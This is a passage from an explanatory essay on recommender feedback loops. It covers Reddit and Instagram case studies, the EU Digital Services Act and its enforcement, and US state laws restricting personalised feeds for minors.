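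Between December 2016 and February 2017, software randomly assigned 1,104 discussions of such articles to three groups. In the first, a message encouraged readers to check the article and post links to evidence. In the second, the message also invited readers to vote down unreliable articles. The third had no message. Matias and the moderators feared that fact-checking would backfire, because Reddit might treat the extra comments as a sign of popularity and show the article to more people.

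Both messages made readers more likely to post links. The effect on the ranking is less certain. The test Matias had specified in advance found no significant effect. He then ran an exploratory analysis that accounted for articles with and without messages competing for places in the same ranking. In this analysis, the fact-checking message lowered an article by 25 places out of 300 at the moment of greatest effect. That could matter a lot, since the first page usually showed fewer than ten articles.

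The message that also asked for downvotes had no detectable effect on ranking, although both messages lowered articles' vote scores. That is strange if votes explain the drop of 25 places, and Matias had ranking data for only 516 articles, so the drop is a promising but unconfirmed result. The experiment also involved no retraining, because Reddit's published formula at the time ranked posts by votes and age. It does show how poorly outsiders can predict the effects of their actions. The moderators had a goal and a way to influence the ranking, but the ranking moved, if anything, in the opposite direction to the one they predicted.

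### Misspelt words on Instagram

Matias tried to change the ranking by changing what people did. Instagram had tried the opposite in 2012, when it restricted searches for material that promoted self-harm and eating disorders. Matias and Wright take their account of what followed from *#thyghgapp*, a 2016 paper by Stevie Chancellor and colleagues named after a deliberate misspelling of "thigh gap". The paper examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had replaced the restricted tags with misspelt ones, which became more elaborate over time. Communities that used these variants had 15 to 30 per cent higher participation and support, and their posts contained more references to self-harm.

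The restriction changed the search system but left users free to adapt. They still wanted to find each other, and they could invent a new spelling in seconds, while the company had to notice each spelling before it could restrict it. When a rule targets words, people learn which words to avoid. Such a rule may also separate the most committed users from those who would have moderated them, though this is only one possible explanation of the difference in content.

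Matias and Wright conclude that the activists who pressed for the restriction unknowingly made Instagram more harmful to young people. The evidence does not quite establish this, because there was no comparison group without the restriction, and the people who learned the new tags may have been more committed to begin with. The restriction might also have protected newcomers who typed the ordinary word and found nothing. But counting only searches for the restricted tags would have made the restriction look successful, so anyone who intervenes in a loop also needs to track where people go next.

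### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the broadest attempt to regulate recommenders. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

| The platform must | What this contributes to steering |
|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters of its recommender, and any options for changing them | Some insight into what the system measures, but not into where it leads |
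| Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling (very large platforms) | A means for each user to opt out |
| Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including those from its recommenders, and reduce them (very large platforms) | A list of harms to avoid, and pressure on the company to use its own means |
| Give approved researchers access to data for studying these risks (very large platforms) | Potentially the best view of the loop that any outsider has had |

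A list of parameters describes how the system responds to users' behaviour, but the outcome also depends on how users respond to the system. Facebook could have described its points for comments and reshares in one short paragraph of its terms of service, but that would not have let readers predict how Polish political parties would respond.

The option of a feed without profiling gives users a real but limited choice. On X, switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes, and people kept following the accounts they had followed while it was on. A ranking without profiling can also still create a feedback loop, for example if it shows everyone the most-clicked videos. How much the option helps also depends on which feed is the default. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the personalised feed,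 and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling as their lasting choice.

Risk assessments require a company to forecast its own effects. The company must also complete an assessment before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. This is the right time to do it, because a short A/B test can miss much of what happens after a full launch. In 2022, Matias and Wright doubted that anyone could yet reliably forecast such effects. They argued that assessments need continuous monitoring as well as general science, and should include the affected communities as equal partners. The risks named in the Act include those to public health, elections, children and mental well-being. The Act does not define what a good feed would do, and governments have good reasons not to decide what their citizens should come to like.

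The rule on researchers' access may turn out to be the most useful of these. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request data that platforms don't publish. They could ask for the linked records that Pedreschi and colleagues found missing, then look for the loop's effects directly instead of reconstructing them from outside. They would still depend on the company to keep such records in a usable form.

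The Commission's enforcement began with transparency. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue verification badges, its archive of advertisements and its obstacles to researchers' use of public data. The fine did not concern how X ranks posts, but the Commission extended its investigation to X's recommender the following month. In February 2026 it addressed the loop itself, in a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks of an addictive design, including endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission suggested that TikTok would have to change the basic design of the service. TikTok rejected the finding, which is not a final decision.

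The Commission's guidelines on protecting children, published in July 2025, come closest to specifying how a loop should work. They recommend that platforms give more weight to what young users say they want than to signals inferred from their behaviour. This would change the measurement that the rest of the loop depends on, but children could still ask for things that are bad for them.

### American rules for young users

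In the United States, New York and California have taken a blunter approach. New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in 2024, prohibits social media companies from giving under-18s an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this as a feed that selects or ranks posts using information associated with the user or their device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules. She published a draft in September 2025.

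California passed a similar law in 2024. The industry association NetChoice challenged it as a violation of free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it, including the restrictions on feeds. The law initially covers only users a company knows to be minors. From January 2027, its text requires companies to reasonably determine that a user is an adult before giving her such a feed.

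These laws give regulators and parents a strong way to intervene, because they cut the connection between what a child does and what the app shows her next. But they don't let anyone see more of the loop, and they aim only to stop personalisation. Matias and Wright found no evidence that giving algorithms less information steers feedback in a beneficial direction. A teenager's feed would still depend on the accounts she follows, some of which an algorithm may have suggested to her friends, and on creators who make their videos for adults' personalised feeds. She could also lie about her age or move to an app that the law doesn't cover, much as Instagram's users moved to new spellings.

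The laws could nevertheless produce evidence that companies' own tests have not. If a state enforces its restrictions, researchers can compare its 17-year-olds with those in a neighbouring state that has none, and follow both groups after they turn 18. Unlike the participants in most experiments, some of them would have spent years without a personalised feed before switching one on.
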